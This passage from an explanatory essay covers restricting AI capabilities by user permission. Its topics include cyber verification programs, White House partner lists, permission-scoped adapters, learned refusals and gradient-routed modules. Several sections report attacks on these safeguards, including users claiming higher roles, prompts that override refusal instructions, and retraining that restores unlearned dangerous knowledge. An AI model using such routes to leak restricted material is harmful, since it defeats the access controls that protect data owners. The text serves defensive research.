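Need-to-know is the weakest match. Suppose an approved tester asks Mythos to break into a particular server. Her account shows that she does this kind of work, and her employer has promised that someone authorizes each test. Neither fact shows that the server's owner has agreed, and if the model asks her, she could lie.

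A capability token would help here. The server's owner could issue a token that names the server, permits testing for a week and can't be forged. The safeguards could require this token before the model attacks anything. Anthropic already asks for similar proof when a customer links a cloud account, by having the customer run a command that only an account administrator can run. Tokens would be less useful for writing an exploit offline, where no particular server is involved.

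The AI companies' programs lack two features of government clearances. First, US agencies are generally supposed to accept one another's clearances, but AI companies have no common standard, so a firm that satisfies Anthropic has to satisfy OpenAI separately. Anthropic's approval doesn't transfer even between two accounts at the same company. Second, no independent body hears appeals. A refused applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

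### Managed access to biological tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use specialized AI tools, such as those that design proteins or predict the effects of a mutation. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework for managed access to these tools. Under managed access, a developer makes a tool available to legitimate users while keeping it from people who might misuse it.

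Single-purpose models, such as one that only designs viral proteins, are in one respect easier to control than a general chatbot. A developer can put one label on the whole model without also restricting unrelated uses such as cooking advice. Dominance and clearances then work much as they do for files.

Enforcement is harder. University laboratories build many of these tools and often publish the weights, after which nobody can check who uses them. A laboratory that keeps the weights on its own server has to vet strangers from all over the world, probably without the staff to do it. It also has less evidence about applicants than a cybersecurity company does. Hackers who report flaws responsibly build a public record of named credits. Biologists have publications and university posts, but these are weak evidence that someone can handle a dangerous design safely, and the biosafety certificates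 that Wybitul suggested differ between countries.

A shared vetting service would make sense for small laboratories. Each could then concentrate on judging how dangerous its tool is, which it understands better than anyone else.

### The White House list of trusted partners

A US executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers who join a voluntary framework to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access to the strongest models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the same section rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

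In practice the government has had more influence than that wording suggests. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that the government had opposed an Anthropic plan to widen access to Mythos. In June officials ordered the company to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). The government agreed to lift the controls about two and a half weeks later (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

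Later in July, CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The report relied on two unnamed people, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts may be accurate, because the order does not require companies to submit a list, but a company that has just had to suspend two models has a strong reason to submit one anyway.

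Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework would require developers to store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. These are ordinary precautions in multilevel security. The selection of partners is much less clear, and Axios could not establish which organizations would qualify or whether foreign governments could. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

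A hospital group that wants to become a trusted partner deserves at least as much information about the selection criteria as someone applying for a security clearance. The government publishes its guidelines for granting clearances, and people it turns down can usually appeal. Officials may have good reasons to hide how they test models for dangerous abilities, since the details could help an attacker, but those reasons hardly apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

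### Who gets to defend themselves

The main objection to all these programmes is that they give AI companies power over other people's security. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Defenders used to compete on talent, data and equipment, but now a company without access may miss flaws that its competitors or attackers can find.

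Anthropic answers that general release would be worse. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June, states that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model widely. In October its public models still blocked most cyber work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) defends this choice on the ground that cybersecurity is dual-use. The company has meanwhile widened access in steps. It offers free scans to open-source projects, has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and is sending engineers to help defend systems such as power grids and water supplies.

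This is a good argument for restricting access, but not for letting the seller choose who gets it. Anthropic sells Claude Security and also decides which other companies may build security products on Mythos. It may handle those applications fairly, but a rejected competitor has no way to check. Axios also noted that selective access helps the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to release. Government involvement doesn't solve the problem while the government's own criteria are secret.

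A common certificate would reduce the companies' power. Much of the evidence that Anthropic accepts, such as testing accreditations, already comes from outside bodies, so one of these bodies could probably examine applicants for every developer. The companies could still refuse someone with a certificate, but would have to explain why. However, an attacker who fooled the examiner could use every company's models, and a defender it wrongly rejected would lose access to all of them. Applicants would therefore need a quick and independent way to appeal.

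The value of any restriction also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. One benchmark isn't much evidence about hacking ability. But if unrestricted models catch up, verification will mainly slow defenders, and the companies should relax their tiers quickly.

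## Company models trained on documents with different permissions

Companies often want a model trained on their own files. Those files usually have access rules already, so the company only has to make the model follow the rules its file server enforces, whereas the developer of a public model has to work out what is sensitive. The company's problem is therefore much closer to the original military one.

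Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of texts. Suppose the ministry fine-tunes one model on all four of its documents. The training program adjusts the same weights for each document and doesn't use the labels. When Ben asks which codes the ministry has broken, nothing in the model shows that he is the one asking or that the answer comes from a file he can't open. Like the joint model of biology and cyber files, the ministry's model takes the join of its files' labels, so only Chloe should use it.

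*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici) warns that training a model on restricted files could expose their contents to staff who aren't allowed to see them. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) adds that telling the model to withhold certain information helps only partly, because users can override such instructions with cleverly worded prompts.

### Retrieving only permitted documents

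The ministry could instead leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages most relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. If the search covers only files that Ben may open, the list of broken codes never reaches the model. Ordinary software checks his permissions before the model receives anything, and a change in those permissions takes effect with his next question.

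But this does nothing about files the model has already learned from. Jayaraman and colleagues assume in their formal treatment of retrieval that the company has not fine-tuned the model. A few retrieved passages also can't teach a model the patterns that run through thousands of reports, which is one reason to fine-tune.

Permissions can also cover only part of a file. A hospital accountant might need the bill in a patient's record but not the diagnosis. If the search returns the whole record, the model also sees the diagnosis and might reveal it. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for cases like this, where a model is allowed to see more than it is allowed to tell a particular user.

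### A separate adapter for each set of files

Jayaraman and colleagues still fine-tune the model, but they store the results separately in small LoRA corrections called adapters. For a weight matrix W, the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the shorter dimension of B and A is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

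The company sorts its files into security domains, each containing records that require exactly the same credentials, and trains one adapter on each domain. When a user sends a question, the surrounding system looks up that user's list of domains and switches on only the matching adapters. The user can't see or change the list. *AdapterSwap* (2024) had already proposed that an adapter should inherit the access category of its training data, which is Denning's rule applied to an adapter instead of a whole model.

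Jayaraman and colleagues call an answer "relevant" if the model produced it using only the adapters for the user's domains and the weights shared by all users. They define access control as correct if every answer to every user is relevant. The proof relies mostly on restricted files changing only their own adapters and the system never switching on an adapter the user lacks permission for. If the shared weights contain nothing from restricted files, Ben's answers are the same as if the ministry had never trained on the list of broken codes. This satisfies noninterference, apart from side effects such as timing.

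A user without permission to see sensitive details can still get some help. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that chooses, for each request, between "revealing" adapters trained on the original text and "defended" adapters trained on versions with sensitive details masked or blurred. Using a defended adapter resembles giving the ground crew a sanitized entry for Flight 007. It is only as safe as the masking, since someone may be able to infer the missing details from the rest.

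### Testing the separation

A proof about the design doesn't show that the company's software follows it, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose two tests. An auditor logs in as users with different permissions and compares the answers.

The Utility Gap Index measures how much worse the model does with the wrong adapter than with the right one. For example, the auditor asks finance questions with the finance adapter on, asks them again with the personnel adapter on, and subtracts the second accuracy from the first.

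The Domain Distinguishability Index is based on a technique that attackers use to find out whether a text was in a model's training data. With the finance adapter on, the auditor scores finance and personnel documents by how well the model predicts their text. The index is the probability that a random finance document scores higher than a random personnel document. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

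Jayaraman and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, Mistral with seven billion, and four public datasets divided into three to ten domains. They added a fifth dataset for the published version. When each user had one domain, the distinguishability index was between 0.93 and 1.00 in every test. The accuracy gap reached about 50 percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They consider a gap above 20 points enough to infer that access control is working.

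Both tests can detect a system that switches on the wrong adapter, but neither directly measures how much of a forbidden file a user can extract. A small accuracy gap is also hard to interpret. It can occur without a leak if the original model already answers the questions correctly or if the permitted user gets poor answers.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) interprets the distinguishability index the opposite way. It reports values of about 0.61 to 0.65 for a similar system and treats anything above 0.5 as a sign of weak privacy, because the adapter's behaviour then reveals what it learned from. That would matter if outsiders could query the adapter. Here, only people who are allowed to read the files can query it, so Jayaraman and colleagues' interpretation makes more sense for access control.

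### Users with several permissions

The ministry's four documents have four different labels, so they form four domains. Ana and Ben may each read three of the documents, and Chloe may read all four. All three people need more than one adapter, which will be common wherever a high clearance includes everything below it.

Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving such users. "Activate" switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects. "Merge" combines them into one adapter beforehand. "Union" trains a new adapter on all the files that a particular combination of permissions covers. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, when each user of the Llama model had access to two domains.

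| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security) | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1 (news stories) | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Union did best on every dataset. The low figures for the other two methods mainly reflect a loss of quality, because separately trained adapters interfere with each other when they run together. Activate's performance collapsed with more than two domains. Merge declined less, but it also got worse with each added domain.

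Union's drawback is that it requires a lot of training. As with separate models, the number of possible combinations grows quickly, but a company needs adapters only for those that somebody holds. The ministry needs three. This still takes much less computation than training a complete model for each clearance, but whenever a file changes, the company has to retrain every adapter trained on it.

An earlier proposal, *SecureLLM* (2024), aimed to limit training to one run per group of files and then combine the results. Nobody seems to have found a reliable way to combine them. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether adapters interfere because their corrections point in similar directions. A merging method designed around those directions did no better than plain averaging. However, their merged adapters answered only about 0.5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly with Llama and 1.2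 percent with Mistral, so there was little knowledge for merging to preserve.

Using fewer adapters at once may work better. *AC-LoRA* selects the permitted adapters whose training documents are most similar to the user's question. But *SEQR* (2025) points out that a selector trained on examples from several protected collections can itself leak them. Under Denning's rule, such a selector needs the join of those collections' labels.

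A user's permissions are also sometimes too broad for the task. If Ana uses all three adapters to draft a note and saves it where Ben can read it, the note may contain Top Secret material. Labeling the note with the join of the adapters' labels would stop Ben from reading it, but the labels on shared files would then drift upwards, as they do under a high-water mark. *SecureLLM* suggests that someone writing to a less cleared colleague should use only the training that both may access, which is like opening a session at a lower label.

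### Teaching one model to respect roles

Other researchers keep all the knowledge in one model and try to control what it tells each user. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *SudoLM* with a secret key, a string of ten random tokens placed before the user's question. They trained a model to answer medical questions when the key was present and refuse them when it was absent. Their data came from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors, a fifth of which they kept for testing. They also tested whether the model still answered 1,000 non-medical questions. They concluded that the key controlled access without harming the model's general usefulness.

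The key was designed mainly to resist guessing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, so nobody will guess the right one. An attacker would do better to look for a prompt that gets past the refusal without the key. A stolen key is also a problem, because the model learned that key in training and the company would have to retrain the model to replace it.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply written access rules. They took two collections of questions about databases and gave each database four roles, the broadest with full access and the narrowest limited to a few harmless tables. A model had to write a database query if the user's role allowed it and otherwise reply "Access Denied". When GPT-4o-mini made the decision in one step, it allowed about 29 percent of the forbidden requests in one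 collection, Spider. When one copy of the model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules, the share fell to 14 percent.

Fine-tuning worked better on familiar data. A Mistral model trained on Spider databases allowed 7 percent of forbidden requests on Spider and 19 percent on BIRD, the second collection, where 44 percent of its refusals were wrong. Every approach got worse as policies got longer. The two-step check's combined score for catching forbidden requests and avoiding false refusals fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

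Klisura and colleagues chose databases because an ordinary program can determine the right decision exactly, and they used one to grade the models' answers. A company with this kind of data should let the database enforce the permissions. The results matter more for tasks such as summarizing, where no program can supply the right answer and models may do worse.

Two later methods act on the model's internal activity instead of relying on written rules. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognizably different activity when the prompt gives the user a different role. They averaged the activity for each role to get a reference point, or anchor. If the activity h during a new question is close to the anchor c for the user's role, the model answers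 normally. If it is very far away, the system refuses. In between, the system adds the correction

α(c − h) − β[(c₁ − h) + … + (cₖ − h)],

where c₁ to cₖ are the anchors of roles the user doesn't have, and α and β set the strength. This pulls the activity towards the user's role and pushes it away from the others. It requires no training.

PERMIT, from an overlapping group of researchers, learns a separate adjustment for each permission level. Each adjustment changes only a small part of the model's internal activity, because most of the difference between permission levels lies in a few dimensions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of that difference.

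The table compares the three methods that report leakage. The row for role-conditioned refusals covers the two-step check without worked examples in the prompt. Each study measures leakage differently, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| | Klisura and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Mistral | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma, with 7 or 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 8 and 7 billion weights |
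| Data | About 55,000 database questions | 11,000 questions for five company departments | About 16,000 hospital documents, four roles with four levels each |
| Leakage in normal use | 5–16% of forbidden requests allowed | Restricted-term rate of 0.5–0.9% | 0–2.5% of answers |
| Effect on permitted work | 9–23% of refusals were wrong | Answers scored 75–84 out of 100 for meeting the permitted request | Answers scored 80–83 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness |
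| Attacker | None | User claiming another role, who succeeded in 8–10% of attempts | User claiming a higher role, with 1% leakage on Llama |

Zhang and colleagues' normal-use figures are weaker evidence than their attack results, because models without any access rules used restricted terms at a rate of only 2.5 to 4.7 percent. Attackers succeeded about 90 percent of the time against an unprotected model and about 30 percent when the prompt contained the access rules. But the study assumes that an attacker can send unlimited questions. If one attempt in ten works and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

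Sun and colleagues' test was harder, because the forbidden details were in the prompt. Without access rules, both models leaked in about 97 percent of cases. PERMIT stopped almost all of these leaks, and Llama still gave as many of the permitted details as before. If the restricted fields are marked, though, the company can delete them before the model sees the record, so PERMIT is more useful for free text in which nobody has marked the restricted details.

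### An absent adapter and a learned refusal

If the broken-codes adapter is off, no wording of Ben's question can make the model repeat the list, because none of the active weights were trained on the list. An attacker has to trick the login system or find a file that was put in the wrong domain. Both are familiar problems that ordinary security tools can deal with.

A model trained to refuse still has access to the information, so the safety of this approach depends on how the model responds to untested prompts. The attacks in these tests were fairly simple. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PERMIT offers no formal guarantee and recommend using it to strengthen existing access control, not replace it.

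Zhang and colleagues argue that separating knowledge by permission is impractical because restricted knowledge is entangled with a model's general abilities. This is a good objection to removing knowledge from a finished model, but it doesn't apply to files that a company adds later, since each adapter is kept separate from the start.

Adapters also make staff changes easier to handle. When Ana moves to another department, the ministry edits her list of domains. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trained a single adapter to serve every role and left open how to add or change roles without retraining it.

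However, adapters do not guarantee this kind of protection. *Locket* (2025) uses them to make a model refuse certain tasks, so a customer who has paid for one feature gets a model with refusal adapters for all the others. If a refusal adapter fails to load, the customer gets that feature free, whereas a missing adapter in Jayaraman and colleagues' system only makes the answers worse. Combining the refusal adapters made the model answer every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, ..." until the researchers limited the strength of the merged adapters.

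### Documents and abilities

Jayaraman and colleagues' guarantee covers the files used to train an adapter, not everything the model knows about their subject. In their tests on WMDP, for example, switching off the biology adapter removes what Llama learned from a set of questions about dangerous biology, but not what it had already learned about biology in its original training.

This is fine for most companies. A drug company wants to protect its unpublished trial results and doesn't mind if every employee can ask about published virology. But an AI developer wants to restrict a dangerous ability, which may come entirely from public text. No single document contains the ability, so the developer can't restrict it by putting one file in a restricted domain. Restricting every document that contributed would remove much of biology, and even then the model might work out some of what was missing,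 as the chess models did with check.

Learned refusals can restrict a subject without anyone having to find out which training documents taught it to the model, as Liu and colleagues did with medicine. Adapters give a much stronger guarantee but cover only what the company can separate before training. An adapter added afterwards can't restrict an ability that the model picked up in its original training.

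## Network modules that can be switched off for each user

The surest way to keep an ability from someone is to give that person a model that never learned it. A developer could sort its training text by subject and train a separate model for each group of users, using only the subjects that group is allowed to access. A virologist's model would learn virology but not cybersecurity or nuclear physics, and an unknown user's model would learn none of the three.

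Filtering is expensive because every combination of fields needs a separate model. Each added field doubles the number of training runs, so four fields need 16. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The developer also has to keep every model running, including those that hardly anyone uses. It could save some training by building one general model and training copies of it further in different fields, but it would still have to run all the copies.

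### Filtering before training and removal afterwards

There is good evidence that filtering training data works. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on text without dual-use biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4 percent of the main training documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but they scored at about chance level on questions about dangerous biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately.

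The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so this isn't a huge obstacle in absolute terms. Good text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the collection of papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost its creators more than $200,000.

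Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied an abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that a developer could therefore connect a filtered model to a library of restricted papers that only trusted users can open. One training run would then serve all users, and ordinary software would check their permissions. But a virologist would probably find a model with a few papers in its prompt much less useful than one trained on thousands.

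The cheaper alternative is unlearning, which changes a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test of whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Deeb and Roger applied an unlearning method to a set of facts, such as the years of different historical events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. Since the facts reveal nothing about one another, any that the model recovered without retraining on them must still have been in its weights.

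For every unlearning method tested, retraining brought accuracy on facts from the model's original training back to at least 88 percent of what the model without unlearning reached after the same retraining. This was at settings that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. As a check, the researchers retrained a model on some invented birthdays and asked about others it had never seen. It got at most 31 percent right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The test can't be used for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

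*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that unlearning mostly hides dangerous knowledge and leaves it in the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) adds that methods which alter a model's activity or output while it runs, without changing the weights, may have the same weakness. A developer who wants an ability to be absent for some users, not just hidden, therefore has to plan for that during the original training.

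### Deciding where a model learns

A training program adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text, following a quantity called the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that blocks some of these adjustments depending on what the text is about, so the developer chooses where in the network the model learns about each topic.

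In one experiment, researchers confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activity. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became linked to that dimension, although the researchers had not applied this restriction to them. They named this effect absorption, in which related learning tends to collect in a part of the network that already specializes in something.

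Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used gradient routing to build a model with removable parts. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer of a language model has a block, known as an MLP, that seems to hold much of its factual knowledge. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds a small module beside it for each restricted field. If h is the activity entering the blocks, the output is

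m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h),

where E₁ is the core block, E₂ to Eₙ are the modules, and each m is either 1 or 0. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. With four restricted fields, n is 5.

The label on each batch of text determines which parts of the network process it and which parts are trained on it. The table gives the settings for the main experiment. "Core" here means all the shared weights, including those outside the MLP blocks.

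| Training text | Parts that predict the text | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Whichever parts made the prediction |
| Virology | Core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core in half of batches |

The random module is meant to keep the model's general performance from depending much on which modules are on. To serve the stranger, the developer sets m₂ through m₅ to 0, so the modules contribute nothing in any layer. For the virologist, it sets the virology module's m to 1. This is a gate in the strict sense because software outside the model makes the choice, and no wording of a prompt can change it.

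### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues measure each ability by how well the model predicts text from that field. The usual score is the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Losses are hard to compare across subjects, so they convert them into a compute ratio by asking how long an ordinary model, trained on everything, took to reach the same loss:

compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needed to match the tested model's loss) / (steps it needed to reach its own final loss).

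Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers reaches 2.60 at step 12,000 and 2.50 at the end. If GRAM has a loss of 2.60 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for permitted fields and 0 for forbidden ones. In practice, the ratio for forbidden fields is well above 0, because a model that has learned English and general science can predict a good deal of a virology paper.

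In this made-up example, a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a loss only 4 percent higher, not to the model losing 40 percent of its virology knowledge. Progress is slow late in training, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of computation.

### Stories and scientific papers

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics, including alien encounters, as restricted and trained a model with 26 million weights. They compared it with five separately filtered models, with adapters added to a filtered model, and with an unlearning method called MaxEnt. The last column gives the results after they briefly retrained each model on the restricted topics.

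| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Forbidden topics | Forbidden topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to the filtered models in every column, with one training run instead of five. With MaxEnt, the forbidden topics returned almost completely. Given a story opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

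The second experiment, which was closer to a developer's actual problem, trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module had 49 million weights. GRAM again performed roughly as well as filtering on general text, permitted fields and forbidden ones, with a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering, whereas retraining mostly undid the effects of MaxEnt.

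Adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. They could restrict a whole field here, unlike in the company systems, because the base model had learned only from filtered text. When the researchers switched on all four fields at once, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, but the adapters interfered with one another and all their scores fell. In a smaller test, GRAM gave similar results whether its modules were small MLP blocks or adapters, so the difference probably comes from how the added parts learn rather than from their shape.

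To test whether the method still works in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more text for the larger models, and compared it with a filtered model that kept only virology. GRAM's results stayed close to the filtered model's at every size. The compute ratio on forbidden fields fell as models grew, perhaps because small models learn mostly general language skills from any text, while larger ones also learn the specialized content that a filtered model misses.

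The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was also higher than the trend. The researchers attribute this to changing how their program combined updates without making a matching change to how often it sampled the restricted text.

The trend is also relative to ordinary models of the same size. Larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work. A large model that scores 0.5 on virology predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model of its size did halfway through training, which may be better than a fully trained smaller model. If the danger begins at some fixed level of skill, a falling score doesn't guarantee that a larger model stays below it.

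### Half the labels missing

These tests assumed that every piece of text had the right label. Roland and colleagues also trained models of 400 million weights after removing the labels from a random half of the training text. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabeled half as general text, so the virology in it went into the shared weights. With every restricted field switched off, both methods scored 0.85 on those fields, while GRAM scored 0.60. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two methods.

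GRAM trained the core and all the modules together on unlabeled text. This probably worked because of absorption. Labeled papers had already made the virology module good at virology, so that module took up much of the new learning from unlabeled virology papers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) saw direct signs of this in a bilingual model in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a forerunner of GRAM. Unlabeled text in the language they wanted to remove mostly changed the weights they had set aside for it. Less of the learning from this text leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

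This could matter a great deal to developers who have to label a training corpus. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use keyword lists and classifiers that need little compute. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the documents it should flag, but that only 44 percent of the documents it does flag are correct. If a corpus had a million restricted documents, a classifier with those rates would miss 20,000 of them and wrongly flag about 1.25 million others.

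Filtering removes the 1.25 million harmless documents for everyone, and every user's model learns from the 20,000 dangerous ones. Under GRAM, the module still learns from the wrongly flagged documents, so they remain useful to people with access to it, and absorption should pull some of what the classifier missed into the module. A developer might even label only the clear cases. That would reduce one kind of over-classification, since doubtful documents would no longer have to get the restricted label.

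However, real classifiers don't miss documents at random. One trained on English journal articles might miss nearly every laboratory protocol in Portuguese, and the virology module would then have few labeled examples of them to help it absorb the rest. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. Shilov and colleagues provide some reassuring evidence. They used a real classifier's labels to isolate biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, and their method removed biology while keeping other knowledge better than two kinds of filtering did. But it slowed general learning by about 6 percent, and the model had only 254 million weights.

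### A small attack and an indirect measure

The retraining attack on GRAM used only 512 passages from each forbidden field, about half a million tokens, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much. The amount also stayed the same as the models grew, so it fell from roughly 22 percent of a field's training text for the smallest model in the scaling test to 0.2 percent for the largest. Part of the apparent gain in resistance with size must therefore come from the attack being proportionally weaker, as Roland and colleagues partly acknowledge.

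Shilov and colleagues tested their forerunner of GRAM much harder, measuring how much biology text it took to restore a model to the level of one that had never lost the subject. Their model needed 92 million tokens, the same as a strictly filtered model, while a model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 million. GRAM may well be as durable, but nobody has reported an equivalent test. Durability matters most if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, since customers of a hosted model usually can't retrain it without the developer's help.

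Loss is also an indirect measure of danger. It measures how well a model predicts the next word of a virology paper. Models that do this well are usually more skilled, but they may still be unable to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A more direct test would have experts try to get useful help from the model with the module off, and compare it with the help they get from a model trained on filtered text.

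None of these models had gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If the virology module is on while the model is trained to answer biologists' questions, and the shared weights are being updated too, some of the virology knowledge could move into those weights. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen the separation or weaken it. It would be prudent to repeat the removal tests after post-training and after any later update.

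A user can also supply the missing knowledge. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out what they lack. The reply was that an attacker would first have to feed in a great deal of virology, which takes computing time and gives the developer of a hosted model a chance to notice. This is a fair answer for now, but it gets weaker as models need less help to fill the gaps.

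### Entangled abilities

Every method in this section assumes that the restricted ability can be separated from the permitted ones. For some abilities this may be impossible, whatever the method. The chess models that handled check are a small example.

Virology has the same difficulty. If general biology stays in the core, the model keeps the principles and laboratory methods that virology depends on, and a capable model could reconstruct some of the rest. If the developer moves general biology into the module too, a student who asks how cells copy their DNA gets a worse answer. Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter had a similar drawback, because it also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment to remove biology more thoroughly.

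When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, the words that became harder to predict in their examples were mostly specialized terms, such as "viral" and "latency" in a sentence on herpes or "fission" and "scission" in one on nuclear physics. Ordinary words were almost as easy to predict as before. So the modules hold specialized knowledge, but these examples don't show how much of a virologist's way of reasoning stays in the core.

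Cybersecurity is probably the hardest of the four fields to switch off. The module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, but the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Finding an exploitable flaw depends heavily on understanding code, and no developer would want to deny programmers a model that understands it. Switching off the module might therefore remove the vocabulary of security research but leave much of the model's ability to break into computer systems.

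Even perfect removal of a source can leave some of its facts in a model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related method, tested on a model with a billion weights trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, all articles shared 500 neurons, and each article also used its own random selection of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Turning off an article's selection removed most facts found only in that article but left facts that appeared in several articles. Some facts found only in that article also survived, but a model retrained from scratch without the article could still predict them, presumably because they could be inferred from other articles.

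Keeping shared facts suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but not a developer who wants to remove a dangerous laboratory step described in three papers, because deleting any one paper leaves the step in the model. Ghosal and colleagues can also treat a whole group of documents as one source, as they did with the Harry Potter books, and a developer restricting a field would need to do the same. They object to giving each source a separate module because the model then can't learn across sources and the number of modules grows too large. This objection is strong for six million articles but much weaker for four broad fields that share a core.

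Entanglement limits this kind of access control, which should work best for knowledge that is specialized, precise and confined to a small part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the same about filtering, which has been better at keeping out scientific facts than at preventing general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

### Modules compared with separate networks

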